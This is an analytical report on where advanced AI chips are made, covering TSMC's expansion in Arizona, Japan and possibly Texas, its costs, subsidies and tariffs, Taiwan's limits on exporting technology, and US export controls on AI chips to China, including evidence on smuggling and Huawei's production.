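In January 2026, TSMC had not yet chosen a process for its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan. By April it had chosen N3, and Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan's government had approved the change. The fab will give AI chip designers a source of N3 wafers in a third country, though Kumamoto, like Taiwan, is in an earthquake zone.

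The Texas site is much less certain. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary applied for a local tax reduction on 23 November 2026. The application covers one $22.6 billion fab on a site of more than 3,200 acres (黃, 2026, *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*). Construction would start in 2027. About $14 billion would go on machinery, most of it in 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). TSMC has not made a final decision and is comparing the site with more land in Arizona. The state comptroller has backed the application, and the school district scheduled a hearing for 10 December (KXXV, 2026, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*). The district and the governor would both have to agree.

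### The route of an Arizona wafer

Nvidia's Blackwell is the clearest case of an AI chip that starts in Arizona, because TSMC showed the first Phoenix-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025. The route runs roughly as follows:

1. A blank wafer arrives in Phoenix, probably from one of the few large suppliers, of which the two biggest are Japanese.
2. The fab spends months building up the circuits, with EUV machines from the Netherlands.
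3. The finished wafer flies to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.
4. HBM stacks arrive there, mostly from South Korea.
5. TSMC and its contractors join the dies and memory, then test the result.
6. The accelerators go to server factories in Asia, Mexico or the United States.
7. The servers go to data centres, many of them in the United States.

The wafer in the earlier worked example carried enough good dies for about 20 accelerators. At eight stacks each, those accelerators need more than 160 HBM stacks, plus about one and a half packaging wafers. If Taiwan's packaging lines stopped, TSMC could keep making dies in Phoenix, but they would pile up unfinished.

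**US packaging.** TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, the company confirmed to the Phoenix Business Journal that April (*TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). Electronics360 gives 2028 as the reported opening date for TSMC's two planned plants. GeekRadar notes that the December announcement did not specify when each packaging line would open or which chips it would handle.

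Amkor, the US packaging contractor, may start packaging chips in Arizona before TSMC does. It said in 2025 that its plant near Phoenix would start production in early 2028. TSMC has since signed a ten-year agreement to use Amkor's packaging and testing services, according to 赵's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026). The agreement matters most if Amkor takes on the interposer stage of CoWoS, which TSMC has mostly kept in-house.

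Packaging chips in the United States would shorten the supply route but would not end the dependence on Asia for memory. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which it plans to open in the second half of 2028, but the memory dies will still come from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho. An accelerator made entirely in the United States would need HBM from one of these projects, and until then plants in Phoenix would package imported memory.

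### What production abroad costs

TSMC reports the extra cost as a reduction in its gross margin. According to 张, TSMC said in October 2026 that new overseas fabs would lower the margin by nearly 2 percentage points that year, and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more US fabs start up. Two points of 2026 revenue is about $3.5 billion. The figure covers TSMC's fabs in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona.

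Outside estimates of the US cost gap vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50 percent more than in Taiwan.
- A 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put the ten-year cost of building and running a US fab about 30 percent above that in Taiwan.
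- AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more.
- TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10 percent more.

A simple formula helps to compare these with TSMC's figure. If overseas wafers sell at Taiwanese prices, then

margin reduction = overseas share of revenue × production cost as a share of revenue × extra cost

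Without the overseas fabs, TSMC's production costs would be about 32 percent of revenue. If overseas fabs bring in 20 percent of revenue later in the decade, a cost gap of 10 percent would lower the margin by only 0.2 × 0.32 × 0.1, or 0.6 points. The gap would have to be about 55 percent to lower the margin by 3.5 points.

The most likely explanation is that TSMC's figure includes startup costs. A new fab bears the full depreciation of its tools while it makes few wafers, so its cost per wafer is very high at first. TechInsights' estimate is closer to the cost in a fab that is already busy. TSMC's first fab in Japan, which uses older processes, may also earn less on each wafer for reasons unrelated to location. Chen reported in July 2026 that the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits as output rose, which supports the startup explanation.

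三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports that TSMC's prices vary by technology and place of production. If customers pay more for Arizona wafers, the cost gap with Taiwan is larger than the loss of margin suggests.

Wages probably explain little of the cost gap once a fab is running. TechInsights put labour at under 2 percent of the cost of a wafer and equipment at more than two-thirds, and TSMC buys its Arizona tools from the same suppliers it uses elsewhere. Poor yield doesn't explain the gap either, at least at the first Arizona fab, where the City of Phoenix describes yields as comparable to those in Taiwan.

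Construction is a larger problem. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says the first fab took nearly five years to reach production, compared with about two in Taiwan, and mentions labour problems and rising costs. The five years seem to count from the 2020 announcement, but TSMC still took well over three years from the start of building in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. The Boston Consulting Group study attributed 40 to 70 percent of the US disadvantage to other governments' larger subsidies, though US support has grown since then.

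The extra cost hardly matters for AI chips. A wafer that costs 20 percent more would add about $200 to the $980 of silicon in the example accelerator, which would sell for many thousands of dollars. The increase would matter more to phone makers, whose margins are thinner, yet Apple is the Arizona fab's largest customer. AI chip designers are short of wafers, and paying more for them does not make a fab open sooner.

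### Grants, tax credits and tariffs

**Grants.** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside money for US chip factories. In April 2024, TSMC and the Commerce Department announced a proposed grant of up to $6.6 billion and the plan for a third fab. The award became final that November and also offered up to $5 billion in loans. TSMC receives the grant as it meets milestones. The grant equals about 10 percent of the $65 billion then planned, or 2.5 percent of $265 billion.

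The same law created a tax credit for chip factories and their equipment, originally worth 25 percent of the investment. In July 2025, Congress raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service in 2026 or later. On a $20 billion fab, the credit could be worth up to $7 billion, more than the grant.

To qualify for the credit, construction has to begin by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before the deadline, which may have influenced the timing. The Texas fab would not qualify if construction starts in 2027, unless Congress extends the credit. GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) gives the state's estimate of the local saving there as $354.1 million, less than a twentieth of what the federal credit could provide.

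In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national-security grounds. The order exempted chips for US data centres, so it gave most American AI developers no reason to prefer chips made in Arizona. Its main influence came from the warning that a broader chip tariff might follow.

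The Supreme Court struck down a different set of tariffs in February 2026, when it ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise them. The ruling did not cover Section 232, the legal basis for the chip tariff.

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade and investment deal in January 2026 and signed it through the offices that serve in place of embassies. Under the January terms, a Taiwanese company building a US fab could import chips amounting to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs during construction. Once the fab was finished, the allowance would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

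For a fab designed to make 300,000 wafers a year, the duty-free allowance would be 750,000 wafers' worth of chips during construction and 450,000 afterwards. A company could keep its allowance high by starting another fab before the last one opened. The allowance helps only with chips that the chip tariff would otherwise cover, so its value depends on how broad the tariff becomes.

The Commerce Department attributes TSMC's extra $100 billion to the deal. Its July release also lists $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States. The January terms described the second sum as credit guarantees, which help companies borrow but do not oblige them to build anything. Wei attributed the July announcement to strong demand. He also told analysts that TSMC received US government support, "although we don't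 announce it", so public figures may not show how much the government's help mattered.

### What Taiwan keeps at home

TSMC needs approval from Taiwan's government for large investments abroad. The government long expected overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. In late 2025, officials described a stricter rule, known as N-2, that would let TSMC take abroad only technology two generations behind its newest. Taiwan also lists advanced chipmaking among its core technologies, and people who leak secrets about these technologies abroad face prison.

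The effect of the N-2 rule depends on how officials count generations. TSMC describes A14, due in 2028, as one full generation beyond N2, which would make N2 too new for Arizona that year. If A16 counts as a separate generation, N2 is two generations behind A14 and the third fab could start on time.

So far the rule has not been what holds Arizona back. TSMC began N3 production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so the second Phoenix fab will be more than four and a half years behind. The gap could shrink to about three years for N2, which Taiwan started producing in late 2025. In late 2025 TSMC said it was preparing to bring N2 and newer processes to Arizona faster because of AI demand, AZ Big Media reported. TSMC now also lists A14 for Phoenix, without a date, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). The government's way of counting would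 matter much more if the gap were short.

Many people in Taiwan object to moving production abroad. In 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the opposition Kuomintang, accused the government of selling TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. Critics worry about losing engineers and suppliers as well as the silicon shield. The government has also set limits. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called it impossible.

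TSMC's building plans are closer to Taipei's position. In October 2026, Wei listed only five or six advanced fabs and packaging plants planned abroad, compared with the 13 planned in Taiwan.

### How much US fabs could supply by 2028 and 2030

TSMC does not publish a yearly forecast for Arizona, but its older plans allow an estimate. In 2022 it expected the first two fabs together to make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 300,000 each. The calculation below assumes that later fabs will be the same size. It starts from the 3.4 million leading-edge wafers that Epoch AI's figures imply for TSMC in 2025, and assumes growth of 15 percent a year.

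| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's leading-edge wafers, worldwide | 5.2 million | 6.8 million |
| Arizona, cautious case | 450,000 (9%) | 900,000 (13%) |
| Arizona, optimistic case | 600,000 (12%) | 1.2 million (18%) |

In the cautious case, the second fab averages half its full output in 2028, and three fabs run at full output in 2030. In the optimistic case, two fabs run at full output in 2028 and four in 2030. Larger fabs would raise the shares, and faster growth in Taiwan would lower them. Intel's and Samsung's US fabs would add to the American total.

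The City of Phoenix gives a higher figure, about 30 percent of TSMC's 2-nanometre and newer capacity once all the announced fabs are complete, probably well after 2030. TSMC gave the same figure in 2025, when it planned only six fabs, so the city's estimate may not reflect the July expansion.

AI designers will not get all of these wafers. GeekRadar reports that the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If each were 100 mm² and the defect density matched the earlier example, the chips would take about 170,000 wafers, more than half of the fab's planned output. AMD also plans to make server processors on the 2-nanometre process in Phoenix.

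The second fab's 300,000 N3 wafers a year would be a quarter of what AI chips were forecast to use in 2026, enough for about 1.9 million Rubins or 4.1 million TPU v7s if all of them went to that one chip. Packaging that many TPUs would take about 25,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than a third of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. Nobody has announced US packaging on that scale for 2028. Far fewer accelerators could therefore be finished without Taiwan than the wafer supply would allow, and almost none before the first US packaging plants open.

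By 2030, TSMC's Arizona fabs could probably supply some new accelerators during a stoppage in Taiwan, provided that the packaging plants are running and South Korea can still ship memory. They could not replace Taiwan's output. Because they would produce only 13 to 18 percent of TSMC's usual wafer output, the US government would have to decide whether phones, military systems or data centres came first.

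### One company in several countries

New fabs outside Taiwan reduce the risk that one earthquake or blockade stops all of TSMC's production. If Arizona made 18 percent of TSMC's leading-edge wafers and Taiwan the rest, a concentration index based on countries would fall from 10,000 to about 7,050, but an index based on companies would not change, because TSMC would own every fab. Google and Nvidia would still negotiate with TSMC, which would set prices and decide who gets the wafers.

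The fabs also share technology. TSMC develops each new process in Taiwan and then copies it elsewhere, so a flaw in the process could reach every site that uses it. The Arizona research centre is still only planned, so during a long stoppage in Taiwan, Phoenix would have to solve production problems without much of the company's engineering staff and might not get the next process. The City of Phoenix calls the future site an "independent" manufacturing cluster. That is fair for the buildings, but the site still depends on Taiwan for the knowledge needed to run them.

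## Export controls and the supply of AI chips to China

Because so few companies can make advanced AI chips, a government can keep the chips from a whole country by regulating a handful of firms. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022. China still gets some advanced chips through licensed sales, smuggling and rented data centres abroad. It also makes its own, but in much smaller quantities than TSMC.

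Akimitsu borrows two terms for this kind of power from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state that controls a central point in a network can deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The US does both through its chip rules, which require foundries to find out who designed a chip and what it can do before they ship it.

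China also has chokepoints, including gallium. It produces nearly all of the world's supply, which gives gallium production a score of close to 9,800 on the concentration index. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after the United States announced limits on memory sales to China, and later suspended the ban.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML are not American companies, so an ordinary export ban would not cover most of their sales. The United States reaches them through its foreign direct product rule. For AI chips, the rule requires a US licence when:

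- the chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list
- its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment
- the chip is going to a destination or customer that the rule covers.

The condition about equipment covers practically every advanced chip, because all the leading fabs use American machines. TSMC needs the US government's permission to ship a GPU it makes in Taiwan straight to Shanghai, even though the chip never enters the United States.

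Controls on chipmaking tools also depend on allied governments. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and it requires licences for the more advanced DUV machines. Japan has similar controls.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules. BIS released the first set on 7 October 2022 and has revised it many times.

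| Step | US rule for China | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | licence needed; case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, presumed refusal for stronger ones | October 2022, January 2026 |
| Renting chips abroad | licence needed above a limit on computing power | November 2026 |
| Foundry services | advanced chips presumed to be controlled AI chips unless the maker can show otherwise | January 2025, November 2026 |
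| HBM | licence needed for separate memory stacks | December 2024 |
| Chipmaking tools | licence needed for advanced tools | October 2022, December 2024 |

**Finished accelerators.** The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per number

US export rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. Chips that score below 21,000 are eligible for case-by-case license review, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16) and qualifies. Google's Ironwood scores about 36,900 (2,307 × 16) and does not qualify, nor do Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

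An exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply of the product, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS revises license review policy for exports of certain semiconductors* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists testing by an independent US laboratory and checks on customers and remote users as requirements. Sales to China cannot exceed half of the product's sales to US customers.

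The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first pass through the United States to qualify. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that the importer would presumably pay the 25 percent tariff when the chip enters the country.

**Rented chips.** Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted GPUs in another country if neither the GPUs' owner nor the owner's parent company had its headquarters in China. BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies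 with Chinese headquarters or parents.

That limit equals about 760 H200s or 325 Ironwoods, far fewer than large developers use in their clusters. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing over several sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to US-owned users. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced.

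BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, from January 2025, requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator. The November rule narrowed these routes for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

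Most of the current limits on memory come from a December 2024 BIS rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. It covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, while the accelerator rules cover HBM already inside a finished chip.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

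### TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, China's leading accelerator designer, in 2020 because of US restrictions. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the die but denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at more than 2 million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated almost 3 million. Huawei's later accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs.

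An order this large could have escaped notice because it probably needed only a small share of TSMC's capacity. If each die measured 665 mm² and TSMC's 7-nanometre process had the 0.09 defects per square centimetre cited earlier, a wafer would yield about 42 good dies. Two to three million dies would then take roughly 47,000 to 71,000 wafers, or at most about 5 percent of what TSMC's fabs can process in a month. But TSMC could see the design and its size, so the small volume doesn't fully excuse the company. The 2025 foundry rule makes manufacturers check such orders more closely.

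Huawei also needed memory. The HBM controls in the December 2024 rule did not apply until the end of that month, leaving suppliers time for the stockpiling described earlier. SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung shipped 7 million stacks that month. Epoch AI estimates that they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion if each held 16 gigabytes. HBM purchases by companies other than the four big US designers fell from about $2.65 billion that quarter to $940 million the next.

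Quarterly estimates are uncertain, but such a large fall just as the controls began is good evidence that they cut off legal supply. It also shows the drawback of announcing a control before enforcing it. One month's shipments could equip about 875,000 Huawei 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

### What chips for China cost other buyers

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the US limits on sales to China, but the US government blocked it in April 2025. This left Nvidia with chips it could not sell. The company also built up a large stock of H200s in 2025, before the United States agreed to license them.

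| | H20s written down | H200s in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600,000–700,000 | about 700,000 |
| Origin of the estimate | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's $1.9bn write-down | Reuters |
| Production cost per chip | about $2,900 | $3,480 |
| When Nvidia finished most of them | February to April 2025 | second half of 2025 |
| Scarcest input at the time | packaging | memory |

Epoch AI calculated the cost of each H20 by dividing the write-down by 650,000 chips. Its H20 count matches other published estimates, which supports the cost figure. The H200 count is weaker because it rests on one news report. Nvidia probably meant to sell the H200s in China, but they could have gone elsewhere.

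Making chips for China reduces the supply for other buyers only if their chips need the same scarce input. Nvidia's H20s were packaged when the four US designers were using 98 or 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. At about 27 packages per wafer, 650,000 H20s would take some 24,000 CoWoS wafers, equal to 30 percent of what Google used in 2025. The H20s used CoWoS-S, so they were more likely to reduce the supply of TPUs and AMD's accelerators than that of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

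By late 2025, CoWoS-S was easier to get and memory had become scarce. The H200 stock contains about 99 million gigabytes of HBM3E, enough for 343,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Those B300s would also have needed CoWoS-L packaging, so Nvidia might not have been able to make them all.

Selling China H200s from stock uses no new manufacturing capacity, although a US buyer might want those chips too. Making more H200s would take memory from Blackwell and Google's eighth-generation TPUs, which use the same type of memory. It would not directly take N3 wafers from Rubin, because the H200 is made on TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes.

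The GAIN AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would have made chip companies offer advanced accelerators to US customers before selling them to China. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act and said that its sales to China did not deprive American customers of chips.

The January 2026 licensing rule has a similar aim. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says applicants must show that their exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. This is a better test than counting finished chips, but officials would need to know which wafers, packaging and memory Nvidia could switch to other products, and Nvidia knows that far better than they do.

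So far, licensed sales have taken little supply from US buyers. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Erich Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would cost about $85 million, or 0.2 percent of the 2025 HBM market.

### What China can make itself

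SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines by using DUV machines to expose the same layer several times. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. In December 2025, TechInsights found a chip made with a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone, but its circuits were still less dense than those made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

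Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The TSMC dies may explain part of the gap, because they let Huawei assemble more accelerators than it could with SMIC's dies alone. Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 accelerators with two dies each.

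At a 40 percent yield, producing 1.6 million dies of 665 mm² would take about 52,000 wafers, or 4,300 a month. That is a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity as analysts estimate it, so Huawei could probably get enough processor dies even at a poor yield.

Memory is the tighter limit. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei has since turned to memory of its own design for its Ascend 950 series, so it could produce more chips if its suppliers can make enough of that memory. All these forecasts date from 2025, and actual output in 2026 may have been quite different.

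### Smuggled and rented chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

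Nvidia chief Jensen Huang blamed chip smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't establish its scale.

Senators from both parties also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit. It later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The initial gap of about 50,000 chips is therefore weak evidence of smuggling unless Nvidia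 publishes its second count.

The Information, citing two people who know a former Megaspeed executive, reported that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. In a case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a Bangkok company allegedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald points out that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

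The largest estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, assuming one kilowatt each. At a more typical 1.5 kilowatts, the number would be about a million.

Public trade statistics provide part of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most trade statistics have such gaps. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next, so a server shipped legally through Malaysia would also add to the difference.

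Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If it consisted entirely of eight-GPU servers at $400,000 each, it would include about 220,000 GPUs. The rest of their estimate depends on private data and on shipments through other countries, including the United States.

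The November rule may close some of these routes. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. But they note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they slow the growth of China's computing power. The volumes support them:

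| Source of chips | Number | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s since December 2025 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Huawei in 2026, limited by Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| Huawei in 2026, if it meets its target for dies | 800,000 | 630,000 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China, all years | 1–1.5 million | at least 1 million |
| Broadcom's TPUs, third quarter of 2026 alone | 800,000 | 2 million |

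In the Huawei figures, each 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100, based on peak speed. Even if Huawei met its target, its output for the year would provide less than a third of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Other Chinese chip designers add to the total, but they also need memory.

The table also shows that smuggling may have brought in more computing power than a year of Huawei's production, which is the controls' main weakness. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Still, smuggled chips are expensive. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, which suggests that Chinese buyers can't easily get enough chips.

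Critics of the export controls point out that Chinese developers remain close behind American ones. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Many of these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

If capabilities depended only on computing power, which has grown 3.3-fold a year, a developer seven months behind would have half as much computing power as the leader, and one with a tenth as much would be almost two years behind. Chinese developers probably have less than half the computing power of their American competitors, so something else must be helping them. They may have better algorithms than would be expected given their hardware, or learn from the outputs of American models. Some also use American chips. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot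 AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this.

The gap between models can also be small even if China has a large shortage of chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 50,000 Huawei 910C chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 74 days. China can find that many chips for one model, but finding enough to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users is much harder. The controls probably harm Chinese developers most by limiting these uses. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

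Nvidia argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which can use the revenue to develop better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced accelerator market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. More demand surely helps Huawei, but it cannot make more accelerators without high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia's argument is therefore stronger against banning finished chips than against restricting that memory and those tools.

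Lifting the ban might not reverse China's shift to domestic chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after the United States allowed sales again. That may help explain why so few licensed H200s have arrived in China.

Export controls cost Nvidia much less than the size of the Chinese market suggests, because during a shortage it can sell most of its chips to other buyers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 for H20 chips it wrote down and orders it had already placed with suppliers, but its total revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 with few licensed sales to China. The loss from the controls will grow if supply catches up with demand around 2028, because Nvidia would then have chips to spare and Huawei would have had several more years to win Nvidia's Chinese customers.
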